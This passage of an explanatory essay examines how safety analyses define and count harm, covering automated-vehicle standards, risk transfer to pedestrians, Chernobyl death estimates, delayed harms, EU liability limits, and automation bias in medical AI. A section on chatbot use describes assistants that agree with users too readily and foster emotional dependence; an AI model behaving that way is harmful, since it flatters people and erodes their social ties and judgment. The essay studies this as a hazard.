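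ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. This includes harm from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in what the sensors and software can do, including failures to deal with some foreseeable misuse. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe falls into this category, because Uber's failure to plan for people crossing mid-block is a gap in the specification under ISO 21448.

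The definitions of safety and risk still come from ISO 26262, so damage to the wall and injury to the dog still don't count. Koopman and Widen also find a general assumption that losses will come mainly from crashes. A robotaxi that cannot determine what to do may stop in its lane and block an ambulance behind it without hitting anyone. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, though no one had definitively shown that any of them had hurt a person.

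UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, has the widest definition of loss, covering damage to property and the environment and injury to animals as well as people. The vehicle's overall risk must be acceptable, and adding up all its risks is highly recommended but not mandatory. Its weakness is that the people who write the safety case also define what "safe" means in it. If they don't consider that the vehicle could block an ambulance, the safety case will omit the harm to the patient, even though the definition of loss is wide enough to include it.

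The three definitions treat some typical cases roughly as follows:

| What happens | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering computer fails and the car hits a cyclist | Counts | Left to ISO 26262 | Counts |
| Software works as designed but doesn't expect a pedestrian | Generally drops out | Counts | Counts |
| Car damages a wall or kills a dog | Drops out | Drops out | Counts |
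| Car stops safely and delays an ambulance | Drops out if the stop was intended | Doubtful | Depends on the safety case |
| Total injuries fall but pedestrians' injuries rise | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly | Depends on the safety case |

ISO 26262 could be read more broadly, since it defines a risk as unreasonable if "valid societal moral concepts" make it unacceptable. Delaying ambulances or endangering pedestrians might well qualify. But Koopman and Widen argue that companies working mainly to comply have every incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. A standard can also define harm itself less narrowly, as the UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard does by including psychological injury and long-term damage to health.

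### Fewer injuries, more injured pedestrians

The last row of the table is an example of risk transfer, a change that lowers total risk, or one group's risk, while raising another group's. Imagine a city of 100,000 people, where 80,000 travel by car and also walk, and 20,000 only walk. Robotaxis replace all the human drivers. Assume that everyone runs the same risk while walking:

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
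|---|---|---|
| Car occupants injured per year | 800 | 400 |
| Pedestrians injured per year | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 |
| Yearly risk for someone who rides and walks | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Yearly risk for someone who only walks | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Total injuries fall by 30%, but pedestrian injuries rise by half. Most residents are better off overall because their risk in the car falls by more than their risk on foot rises. The 20,000 who only walk are worse off.

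The people who only walk have taken on extra risk so that other people can be safer, and they get no safety in return. This is a better complaint than inequality, because they were the safest group before and still are, and the gap between the groups has narrowed.

According to Koopman and Widen, this outcome would go against a 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving required that automated vehicles do less harm overall than human drivers. For a single unavoidable crash, it also ruled out sacrificing pedestrians and others who don't directly benefit from the automation to save the people in the car.

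Koopman and Widen suggest a simple way to program that second requirement. Once the software predicts that the car will probably hurt someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but not in a way that endangers anyone who wasn't already in danger. A car heading for a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian to save its four passengers. They accept that this rule won't always minimise the number of people hurt.

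### The case against net risk

Companies such as Waymo and Cruise have mostly argued that their cars are safer than human drivers on balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that this is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Some of their objections concern whether anyone can establish the net figure, and others would apply even if we knew it exactly.

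Deaths are too rare to compare early in a deployment. In the United States, human drivers cause about one death per 74 million miles, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. This objection weakens as fleets accumulate miles, although miles driven before a major software update may no longer count.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers it includes. A new robotaxi on dry city streets is compared with an average that includes twelve-year-old cars, snow and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

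Even a fair-looking comparison can hide what Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy". Suppose a carmaker adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then a computer driver that causes some. The car is still safer than the average car, so the computer driver looks good, but the same car would be safer with a human driving and the braking left on. They cite Noah Goodall's analysis of early adopters of one automation feature, whose adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off. Drawing the system boundary around the whole car gives the software credit for crashes the braking prevented.

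A company can also remove bystanders from its figures by counting only the crashes its vehicles are blamed for. A robotaxi fleet might brake for no visible reason and get hit from behind twice as often as human drivers do. The driver behind would be at fault each time, so the company's count would leave these crashes out. Koopman and Widen want companies to do better than human drivers both on crashes they cause and on all crashes.

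Koopman and Widen's remaining objections concern who gets hurt and how. In one of their deliberately extreme examples, total deaths fall by half, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Hardly anyone would accept that, yet the total doesn't show who the victims are. Koopman and Widen also point out that courts would still find a driver with a clean forty-year record guilty if they ran a red light drunk and caused a crash. They see no reason to excuse a computer driver because its fleet has saved lives elsewhere.

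### Safety as a set of constraints

They propose fixing this by changing the definitions. A system would have acceptable safety when a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints, which are limits stakeholders set on risk or other aspects of the system. These would normally include a limit on total risk. In the imaginary city, the constraints might be "total injuries must fall" and "pedestrian injuries must not rise", and the robotaxis would meet the first but not the second.

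Koopman and Widen broaden the other terms to match. Loss would include negative effects on society, such as a blocked ambulance, and would count no matter who was to blame. Risk would cover patterns of losses as well as single ones, weighted by how much the consequences matter to stakeholders. They also drop the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because a driverless car has to cope even outside the conditions its designers planned for.

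Constraints also help when a full analysis isn't practical. Koopman and Widen concede that a car company can't analyse every way its vehicles might affect a city's emergency services. But it can follow a rule such as "leave the travel lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby", whatever the software calculates about the chance of a collision. This is much like the train designer's requirement for the door. The car's engineers don't need to understand how a fire brigade works, provided someone who does has written the rule.

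Choosing the constraints is difficult. Stakeholders will disagree, and a rule that clears the road for fire engines may push robotaxis into a cycle lane. It is also unclear which groups should have a veto. Pedestrians are an obvious group, but analysts could also separate out elderly pedestrians, or elderly pedestrians at night, and almost any large change will make some sufficiently narrow group worse off. If analysts check twenty groups, and each check has a one-in-twenty chance of falsely showing harm, they should expect about one false alarm even if nobody's risk has risen. Koopman and Widen call their definitions the start of a discussion, and a workable version would at least need to name the protected groups in advance.

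### What refusing costs

The strongest reply to this is that people die while regulators wait. Koopman and Widen attribute the point to Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the think tank RAND, who argued in 2017 that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. On that view, cars even 10% safer than human drivers should be on the road. In the imaginary city, keeping the human drivers means 300 more injuries a year. Those extra victims are as real as the injured pedestrians, although nobody will be able to identify which of them a robotaxi would have spared.

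Koopman and Widen quote another of Goodall's examples, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Goodall says this "may not be acceptable", which is probably right as a prediction about the public, but it doesn't show that rejecting the vehicles would be better when that means 900 more deaths. Koopman and Widen rely heavily on public acceptance throughout, and warn that a loss of trust would hurt the technology in the long term. If they are right, ignoring pedestrians could also lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars, but they don't try to estimate how many.

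HSE's scheme suggests a position between vetoing every transfer and accepting any net gain. Suppose one in fifty of the injured pedestrians dies. For someone who only walks, the yearly risk of death rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 17,000. That is below HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for the public, so the robotaxis could be permitted. But it is well above 1 in a million, so the company would have to do whatever was reasonably practicable to reduce it. HSE did not write these limits for road traffic, but the same structure applies, with an absolute limit on the risk anyone may bear for others' benefit and a duty to keep reducing risks that fall below it.

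That duty matters because there are usually options besides accepting the robotaxis as they are or refusing them. Suppose engineers could spend a year making the cars slow down near crossings, which would eliminate the 100 extra pedestrian injuries. Waiting for the change would prevent 100 pedestrian injuries but leave 400 more car occupants injured. Launching at once looks better on those numbers, but only if the company makes the change, and it has less reason to hurry once the cars are earning money. A regulator could make the permit expire after a year unless pedestrian injuries have come down.

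The case for launching early also assumes that the 30% improvement is real. If it is only a forecast, pedestrians bear a definite risk for a benefit that may not arrive. Koopman and Widen cite the Tempe crash as a warning because Uber's test programme killed someone much sooner than would be expected from human drivers' death rates. Although refusing a proven net improvement leads to avoidable deaths, refusing may save lives when the improvement is unproven. A company that knows less about its total risk therefore has weaker grounds for asking bystanders to accept more.

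## How long after the event does a harm still count?

Very high doses of radiation from a reactor accident can kill people within days or weeks, while lower doses raise the risk of fatal cancer for decades. Nuclear regulators therefore had to decide how much a delayed death should count, and they expressed their decisions as numbers.

### Prompt deaths and later cancers

Since 1986 the NRC has had two health objectives for American nuclear plants. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces their history. Each objective limits the risk from a plant to a small fraction of a risk that people already run:

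| | Prompt deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents | 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from other causes |
| Whose risk | The average person within 1 mile of the site boundary | People within 10 miles |

The cancer objective has no cut-off date, so a death forty years after an accident counts as much as a death after five. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, according to the NRC, so 0.1% of that is an extra lifetime risk of about 1 in 5,000.

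The objective does have a cut-off distance. Drafts in 1982 and 1983 put it at 50 miles. The final policy uses 10 miles, although NRC (1998) noted that the agency's cost-benefit and environmental analyses still used 50. Shrinking the circle looks like a way to leave people out, but it makes this objective stricter, because the objective limits an average. Suppose 50,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant and each runs a yearly risk of 4 in a million, while 2 million people live between 10 and 50 miles away and run a risk of 0.2 in a million:

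| | Within 10 miles | Within 50 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average risk per person | 4 in a million | 0.3 in a million |

Using the wider circle triples the death count and cuts the average risk by more than 90%. An analyst could therefore make the plant look safe by reporting the average risk for the wide circle and the total deaths for the narrow one.

In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed giving delayed deaths less weight. Its limits for the most exposed residents were five times stricter for early deaths than for later cancers. It also suggested that plants spend up to $5 million to avert an early death, but only $1 million to avert a death from cancer. Such a discount is partly justified because someone who dies thirty years after an accident loses fewer years of life than if they had died at once. The argument is weaker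 for people exposed as small children, who may still be young when they fall ill. The 1986 objectives contain no explicit discount, but they permit more delayed deaths than prompt ones, because they limit each to the same percentage of the existing risk and cancer kills more Americans than accidents do.

### Counting Chernobyl's dead

The best-known estimate of deaths from the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 is 4,000, which a United Nations press release made famous in 2005. Scientific American reported that the UN presented the number as new and credited more than 100 scientists, but that it came from a 1996 paper by seven scientists. The paper's lead author, Elisabeth Cardis, said it was never meant to make headlines ten years later.

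Other estimates are up to twenty times higher. Nearly all of them come from adding up the radiation doses of everyone in a population and multiplying the total by a risk of death per unit of dose. Individual doses are measured in sieverts, or millisieverts (mSv) if small, and the total is in person-sieverts. An average European receives about 1 mSv a year from natural sources.

*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018), a briefing on a 2006 study, compares the first three estimates in the table below. The worldwide estimate comes from *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011). The last estimate comes from the radiation consultant Ian Fairlie; the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International gives the arithmetic behind it. The risks per person-sievert in the first three rows and the total dose for the world are back-calculated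 from the published figures.

| Estimated deaths | People counted | Dose | Period | Deaths per person-sievert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the worst areas | 66 mSv each | Lifetime | 0.10 |
| 9,000 | The same, plus others in contaminated areas: about 6 million | 14 mSv each | Lifetime | 0.11 |
| 16,000 | 570 million people in 40 European countries | 0.5 mSv each by 2005 | To 2065 | 0.06 |
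| 27,000 | The world | About 470,000 person-sieverts in total | Lifetime | 0.057 |
| 40,000 | Europe | 400,000 person-sieverts in total | The next 50 years | 0.10 |

The estimates of 4,000, 9,000 and 16,000 count different people, so they don't contradict one another. The toll for the whole of Europe is four times that for the worst-hit groups, even though the later study assumed a lower risk per unit of dose. Fairlie's estimate of 40,000 is higher than Gronlund's 27,000 because Fairlie assumed nearly twice the risk per sievert, though a smaller total dose. With the risk factor of 0.057 that Gronlund had used in an earlier version for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Fairlie's dose would give about 23,000 deaths. WISE International's *The Chernobyl death toll* cites an estimate of 93,000 across Europe, also from this basic method.

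The number of harms a study counts depends as much on the period it covers as on the population. Cardis and colleagues' models predict that the Chernobyl accident will have caused about 41,000 cancer cases in Europe by 2065, only about 5,000 of them in the first twenty years. A study that ended in 2006 would therefore have included about 12% of the predicted cases, although the average European had by then received 85% of the dose.

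Most of these cases would be very hard to detect. Thyroid cancer did rise clearly among people who were children or adolescents in the most contaminated regions, but the disease is normally rare in children, and young children's thyroids in the Gomel region of Belarus received 630 mSv on average. The other predicted cancers are scattered among several hundred million that Europeans will develop anyway. Cardis and colleagues think these predicted cancers are unlikely ever to show up in national cancer statistics.

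### Tiny doses and very large populations

Most of the people in the European estimate received a fortieth of the dose they got from natural sources over the same twenty years. Including them assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose down to zero, which radiation scientists call the linear no-threshold model. If doses below 10 mSv did no harm, the calculation would exclude most Europeans, and almost all the estimated deaths would be in the groups in the first two rows.

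Several expert bodies advise against such calculations. In *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, written for the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021) say that analysts should avoid computing cancer cases from extremely low exposures of very large populations, because the results will be "more misleading than informative". The ICRP's recommendations shape the rules in many countries. World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice* reports that the UN's scientific committee on radiation takes a similar view of doses at or below natural background levels.

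Their case rests on how little anyone can observe at these doses. Researchers derive the risk mainly from people who received much higher doses, above all the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Below about 100 mSv, ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hides any effect. Cells also repair some DNA damage, so the risk at low doses could be smaller than a straight line implies. Cardis and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000 deaths, but warn that the unknown shape of the curve at very low doses adds further uncertainty. The range therefore doesn't really cover the possibility that such doses are harmless.

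But failing to detect an effect is poor evidence that there isn't one. The NRC reviewed the linear model in 2026, under a presidential order to reconsider it, and found no alternative with scientific consensus. It cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv. That limit is twenty times the average European dose from Chernobyl, so the European estimate remains unresolved.

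Limits on individual risk don't resolve this either. Sixteen thousand deaths is four times the toll that made the headlines, but spread over 570 million people it is a lifetime risk of about 1 in 36,000, or less than 1 in 2 million a year. HSE would call that risk broadly acceptable for any one person.

Adding up harm over long periods has an even stronger effect. If a waste store leaks slowly and gives 100 million people 0.001 mSv a year each, it causes about six deaths a year at 0.057 deaths per person-sievert. An analyst who stops after 50 years gets 285 deaths, and one who continues for 10,000 years gets 57,000. The larger total assumes that the population stays the same throughout and that nobody learns to cure cancer. These assumptions are hard to defend as a forecast, but stopping at year 50 is no easier to defend, because it leaves out everyone harmed later.

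Harrison and colleagues do allow the same sums for another purpose. They call collective dose a valuable tool for choosing between protective measures, as long as analysts separate high doses from low ones and the near future from the distant future. A hazard analysis mostly needs that kind of comparison. The designers of the waste store have to know whether a thicker wall is worth building, and they can show its benefit for each group and period without giving one overall death toll. Dropping the low doses entirely would treat them as harmless, which no one has shown them to be.

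The NRC's proposal shows how a regulator can accept the linear model and still stop counting earlier. Its rules have required plants to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. In 2026 it proposed to delete that requirement, arguing that regulators and companies had often applied it "without a reasonable stopping point". Companies would instead take set precautions as doses pass fixed levels. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the requirement to a speed limit with an added duty to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that companies would lose their incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. The change could take effect early in 2027.

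The NRC still uses the linear model to set its limits, and that model assumes that doses below them carry some risk. The agency has judged, perhaps rightly, that reducing those doses further often costs more than it is worth.

### How much a short window misses

The observation window is the period after an event or exposure during which someone counts the harms. A simple model shows how much its length matters. Suppose that each year a constant fraction of the injuries still to come show themselves. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and if the mean delay is m years, a window of t years catches

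1 − e^(−t/m)

of the harm. With a mean delay of 10 years, a one-year window catches 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. A 30-year window catches about 95%.

| Mean delay | 4 weeks | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 7% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 years | 0.8% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 30 years | 0.3% | 3% | 28% | 63% |

These figures hold only if the analyst follows every person for the whole window. If a product went on sale a year ago and has sold steadily since, its average buyer has owned it for six months. With a mean delay of 10 years, only about 5% of the harm from those sales has appeared.

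In principle, an analyst could correct for this by multiplying the one-year count by about 10. But that requires knowing the mean delay, and a one-year study is a bad way to estimate it. If the mean delay were 30 years, the right multiplier would be about 30.

The exponential model can also be too optimistic, because it makes harm most frequent at the start. Solid cancers generally take years to appear. If a disease never appeared in the first five years and then followed the same curve with a mean of 10, a one-year window would catch none of it. The Chernobyl projections depart even further from the model. With a mean delay of 10 years, the exponential model would place 86% of cases in the first twenty years, whereas Cardis and colleagues' models place only 12% there.

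Waiting longer makes it harder to tell which injuries the product caused, because over thirty years people move house, smoke and grow old. The company may also have finished selling the product before the answer arrives. Nuclear regulators avoid the wait by limiting dose, which they can measure at once, and relying on a model to connect the dose with cancers that have not yet appeared. When a worker inhales or swallows radioactive material, the ICRP's method counts the whole dose that the material will deliver over the next 50 years as if the worker received it in the year of intake. For children the calculation runs to age 70. Regulators can therefore count the delayed harm when the exposure happens, provided that the model is roughly right.

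### When the right to compensation expires

Courts can't rely on a model in the same way, because a claimant has to show an actual injury. Legislators also want claims to end at some point, since witnesses forget, companies close and insurers need to know what they still owe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, numbered 2024/2853, sets three time limits, which Product Law Perspective (2026) summarises:

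| Limit | When it starts |
|---|---|
| 3 years to bring a claim | When the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible |
| 10 years, after which the right to compensation generally ends | When the company placed the product on the market or put it into service |
| 25 years instead of 10 | The same date, for injuries too slow to appear in time for a claim |

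Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. DataGuidance reports that developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers under the directive.

The directive's longer limits run from the start of the product's life, whereas an observation window runs from the exposure. Someone exposed to a hazard from a nine-year-old machine has only one year left under the ordinary 10-year limit. If the injury takes 10 years on average to appear, the chance that it appears in that year is 9.5%. Even for someone exposed on the machine's first day, the chance that it appears within the limit is only 63%. The 25-year limit raises that to 92%, but for an injury with a mean delay of 30 years the chance is only 57%.

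When a condition worsens gradually, it isn't obvious when the damage happened. EU Law Analysis (2025) discusses whether the 10-year limit in the older rules, which the directive replaces, violates the right to an effective remedy for such conditions. It also discusses whether the three-year period under those rules could begin once the condition has stabilised, rather than when the victim first learned of it. A later start could let patients learn how ill they will become before they have to sue, but the company might wait decades for the period to begin.

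The directive excludes nuclear accidents to the extent that international conventions cover them, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. For everything else, its limits determine who pays and for how long. They would be a poor guide for a hazard analysis, because an injury in year 26 is as harmful as one in year 24, and the designer can often prevent both with the same change.

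### Harm that builds over months of conversation

Safety tests for chatbots typically score one reply at a time, or at most one conversation. A reviewer can recognise a wrong drug dose this way, but emotional dependence, delusions or loss of skill are harder to detect because they may build over months. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening for half a year, and it is friendly and agrees with him a little too readily. A reviewer might pass every reply, although by the end he has stopped calling his friends. Some developers' criteria for severe risks also favour sudden harms, so both the tests and the criteria can miss a slow one.

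Similarly, after two years of accepting good recommendations, the ambulance dispatcher may no longer be able to plan routes quickly when the software goes down. Testing the recommendations would not reveal this loss of skill, because they were all correct.

Controlled studies of chatbot use have begun to cover longer periods. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to one of three kinds of conversation, some personal and some not. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Researchers can measure these early signs of harm now, as they can a radiation dose.

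Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people (coefficient −0.02). Those who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. The researchers had assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. Without a group of non-users, the changes over time could reflect something happening to the whole population.

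The companion-chatbot study did have such a group. Its 183 participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day, and after 21 days the researchers found no significant difference in social health. This is some reassurance about light use over three weeks, but it is little evidence about someone who talks to a companion for two hours a night over a year.

Some earlier studies ran longer but were much smaller or less controlled. One followed 28 new users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks. In another, people had seven five-minute chats with a bot over three weeks, and they liked and confided in it less as time went on. Bots available by 2021 were much worse at conversation than current ones, so this decline may not show that people lose interest in chatbots too quickly to become dependent on them.

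The table of windows shows roughly what a four-week trial can find. If dependence took three months to appear on average, the trial would catch about a quarter of the cases, and if it took a year, about 7%. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose one regular user in a thousand eventually develops a serious delusion because of the chatbot, after a mean delay of a year. A four-week trial with 981 people would have about a 7% chance of including at least one case, though there would eventually be 100,000 cases among 100 million regular users. Trials of this size suit common, gradual changes in mood and habit. For rare and severe outcomes, researchers need health records or reports from very large numbers of users, because the lawsuits that families have brought against chatbot companies can't show how common these outcomes are.

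Nuclear regulators can act before cancers appear because they have a model relating radiation dose to cancer risk. Researchers also lack a well-established model relating hours of chatbot conversation to the probability of harm, and there is little reason to expect the relationship to be linear. Someone who sees their friends less may turn to the chatbot more, which would make the hundredth hour more harmful than the first. For another user, the novelty may wear off and the later hours add no harm.

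### Which version caused it?

Developers replace their models within months, which complicates even a long study. Caesium from Chernobyl is the same substance in 2026 as it was in 1986, so scientists can keep studying the same exposure. But a year-long study of a chatbot may cover several models that behave differently. If the participants become more dependent, the cause could be the first model, the last one, or the change from one to the next.

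Suppose a developer replaces its model every three months and people use each one steadily. If a harm appears after a year on average, only about 12% of the cases a model causes will appear while it is still in service. The other 88% will appear after it has been replaced, so a dangerous model could look safe the whole time it is in service, and a safer successor could be blamed for the harm. Causes are also hard to identify because users switch between companies' products, and they lose jobs and partners for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

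A study of a withdrawn model can still be relevant when later models share the features under suspicion, such as a tendency to flatter or a memory of earlier conversations, although the developer could fairly object that the details are out of date. Researchers could study those features across versions instead of treating each model as a new product. A developer could also keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for some months after a release and compare them with everyone else. It would have to end the comparison if the old model proved dangerous, and it would learn little about harms that take years to appear.

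For those harms, someone would need a record of which versions each person used and for how long. The scientists who studied Chernobyl could estimate doses for whole regions long after the accident because they could measure and model the fallout. Conversations leave no such trace, so the developer's logs may be the only evidence of exposure. Keeping those logs for decades would mean storing very private conversations, which many users would rather the company deleted.

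## Who answers for harm when a person acts on the system's output?

A chatbot's replies reach the person they may harm directly, but software that reads medical scans affects patients through a clinician, who decides whether to order a biopsy or send the patient home. If the software and the clinician both miss a tumour, the manufacturer can say that its product never touched anyone and that a doctor made the decision. Medical regulators faced this argument long before AI, because a wrong blood test result also causes no injury until someone acts on it.

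### Wrong readings under European medical rules

Manufacturers that sell medical devices in the EU must report serious incidents to national authorities. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which every member state has a representative, explains what counts as one in its non-binding *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023). The incident can be a malfunction, a side-effect, poor instructions, or a mistake that the device's design led the user to make. It is serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health for a patient, a user or anyone else, including a bystander.

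MDCG calls harm indirect when it follows from a medical decision, or from something a person did or failed to do, based on information from the device. Its examples include misdiagnosis, delayed treatment and transfusion of the wrong material. In another example, which Casus Consulting (2024) reproduces from that year's revision of the guidance, a blood pressure monitor gives inaccurate readings, the user gives the wrong dose of medication as a result, and the patient's health seriously deteriorates. The manufacturer has to report this just as it would if the monitor had caught fire and burned someone.

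MDCG asks the manufacturer for a report whenever it can't reasonably rule out the device as a contributing cause, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. This is a low threshold, but a missing report may leave a faulty monitor in use, which is worse than some unnecessary paperwork.

Manufacturers also have to consider errors that somebody caught. They must ask whether an incident could have caused serious harm in less fortunate circumstances, for instance if a third party hadn't intervened or the patient had been more vulnerable, and report it if they can't rule that out. So if software malfunctions and misses a large tumour but an alert radiologist finds it, the manufacturer may still have a serious incident to report, even though the patient is fine. But the manufacturer has to hear about the error first, and a radiologist who corrects a reading in ten seconds has little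 reason to tell the manufacturer.

MDCG treats laboratory tests a little differently, because every test gives some wrong results. If the manufacturer has documented and quantified an error rate, and the test's benefits make that rate acceptable, errors within it are "expected erroneous results". The manufacturer monitors them for trends instead of reporting each one, because authorities would otherwise receive too many reports about tests that perform as declared. But the number of people harmed also depends on how clinicians use the results, which the error rate doesn't measure. If clinicians stop questioning the results, more patients can be harmed even while the test stays within its declared rate.

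### Two probabilities

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, offers a way to keep the clinician in the calculation. It splits the probability of harm into two parts:

- P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs.
- P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation then leads to harm.

Suppose software reads 10,000 scans and misses 200 findings. Clinicians look at every scan and catch 70% of these misses, which leaves 60 patients whose finding nobody has seen. Of those 60, 10% suffer serious harm. If the hazardous situation is "a patient goes untreated because nobody saw the finding", then

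P1 = 60/10,000 = 0.6%

P2 = 10%

P1 × P2 = 0.06%

or 6 patients in 10,000. Now suppose the clinicians are busier, or have come to trust the software, and catch only 40%. P1 doubles to 1.2% and 12 patients suffer serious harm. The software hasn't changed, and a test of its accuracy would give the same score as before.

| | Software misses | Clinicians catch | Nobody sees | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
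| Clinicians catch 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 | 6 |
| Clinicians catch 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 12 |
| Better software, clinicians catch 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 6 |

The last row is awkward for a manufacturer because halving the software's misses leaves as many patients harmed as before if the better software makes clinicians less careful.

The result is no less sensitive to reviewers' performance when the reviewers are good, because the harm depends on the share of errors they let through. If they catch 90% of errors instead of 95%, the harm doubles from 1 patient to 2.

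Analysts disagree about which step in such a chain to call the hazard. ISO 14971 includes incorrect information among its examples of hazards, although, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, points out, information can't injure anyone directly. It describes a patient who goes into allergic shock because a software bug put the wrong medicine on a screen, and labels the steps in two ways:

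| Step | Hazard as the last cause before exposure | Hazard as the device's outward behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Root cause | Root cause |
| Screen shows the wrong medicine | Link in the chain | Hazard |
| Wrong medicine | Hazard | Link in the chain |
| Patient takes it | Hazardous situation | Hazardous situation |
| Allergic shock | Harm | Harm |

The Johner Institute considers both consistent with the standard and mainly wants manufacturers to agree on one. The choice makes no difference for a live wire or a toxic coating, where the fault in the device is also the last cause of the harm. When the device's output is information, the right-hand column seems safer. It is close to Leveson's rule, since the designer controls what the screen shows. A manufacturer that records "wrong medicine" as the hazard may be tempted to rely on the nurse to prevent it.

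### Counting on the clinician

A manufacturer could avoid most of this arithmetic by writing that a clinician reviews every scan and makes the final decision. The software then only makes suggestions, and a missed tumour counts as a clinical error outside the system boundary. This changes the total as much as assuming that clinicians catch all 200 misses, but the manufacturer never has to state that assumption.

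The analyst can instead put the clinician inside the boundary as a safeguard, much as a chemical engineer would include a relief valve. Somebody then has to show, with evidence, how often the safeguard works. ISO 14971 also ranks safeguards. Manufacturers should first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. An instruction for clinicians to check every scan belongs in the last group.

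If a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of a harm, the standard requires it to list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those. A company with no data on reviewers would then have to consider what all 200 misses could lead to, and couldn't assume that clinicians would catch most of them.

A low catch rate can come from difficult cases as well as from too much trust in the software. Clinicians might find 70% of all tumours when they read scans alone, but the tumours that the software misses are probably fainter than average, and clinicians may find only 40% of those even when they pay full attention. The two causes need different remedies, since a reminder to be careful won't make a faint tumour easier to see.

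A randomised experiment can separate the two causes by giving similar doctors the same cases with different advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations were sound for half the doctors, while for the other half the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

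The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. The doctors given faulty advice scored lower even though they had been taught to question the advice and were free to ignore it, so a training course is weak evidence that reviewers will catch errors.

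The trial was small and used written cases instead of real patients. It included no doctors working without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice would have. The error rate was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate, which could have put the doctors on their guard. If so, they might miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful as a safeguard. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help them spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

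Six percentage points is a large drop, but this was a before-and-after comparison. The patients or the workload may have changed over the same months, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. If the effect is real, the catch rate a manufacturer measures at launch will overstate the rate a year later.

The hospital controls much of what determines the catch rate, such as how many scans each clinician reads in a shift. The manufacturer also has some control. It could make the software withhold its answer until the clinician has recorded their own. This should reduce the influence of a wrong suggestion, but it would also take up some of the time the hospital bought the software to save. The manufacturer could also insert old scans with known tumours and measure how many the clinicians catch.

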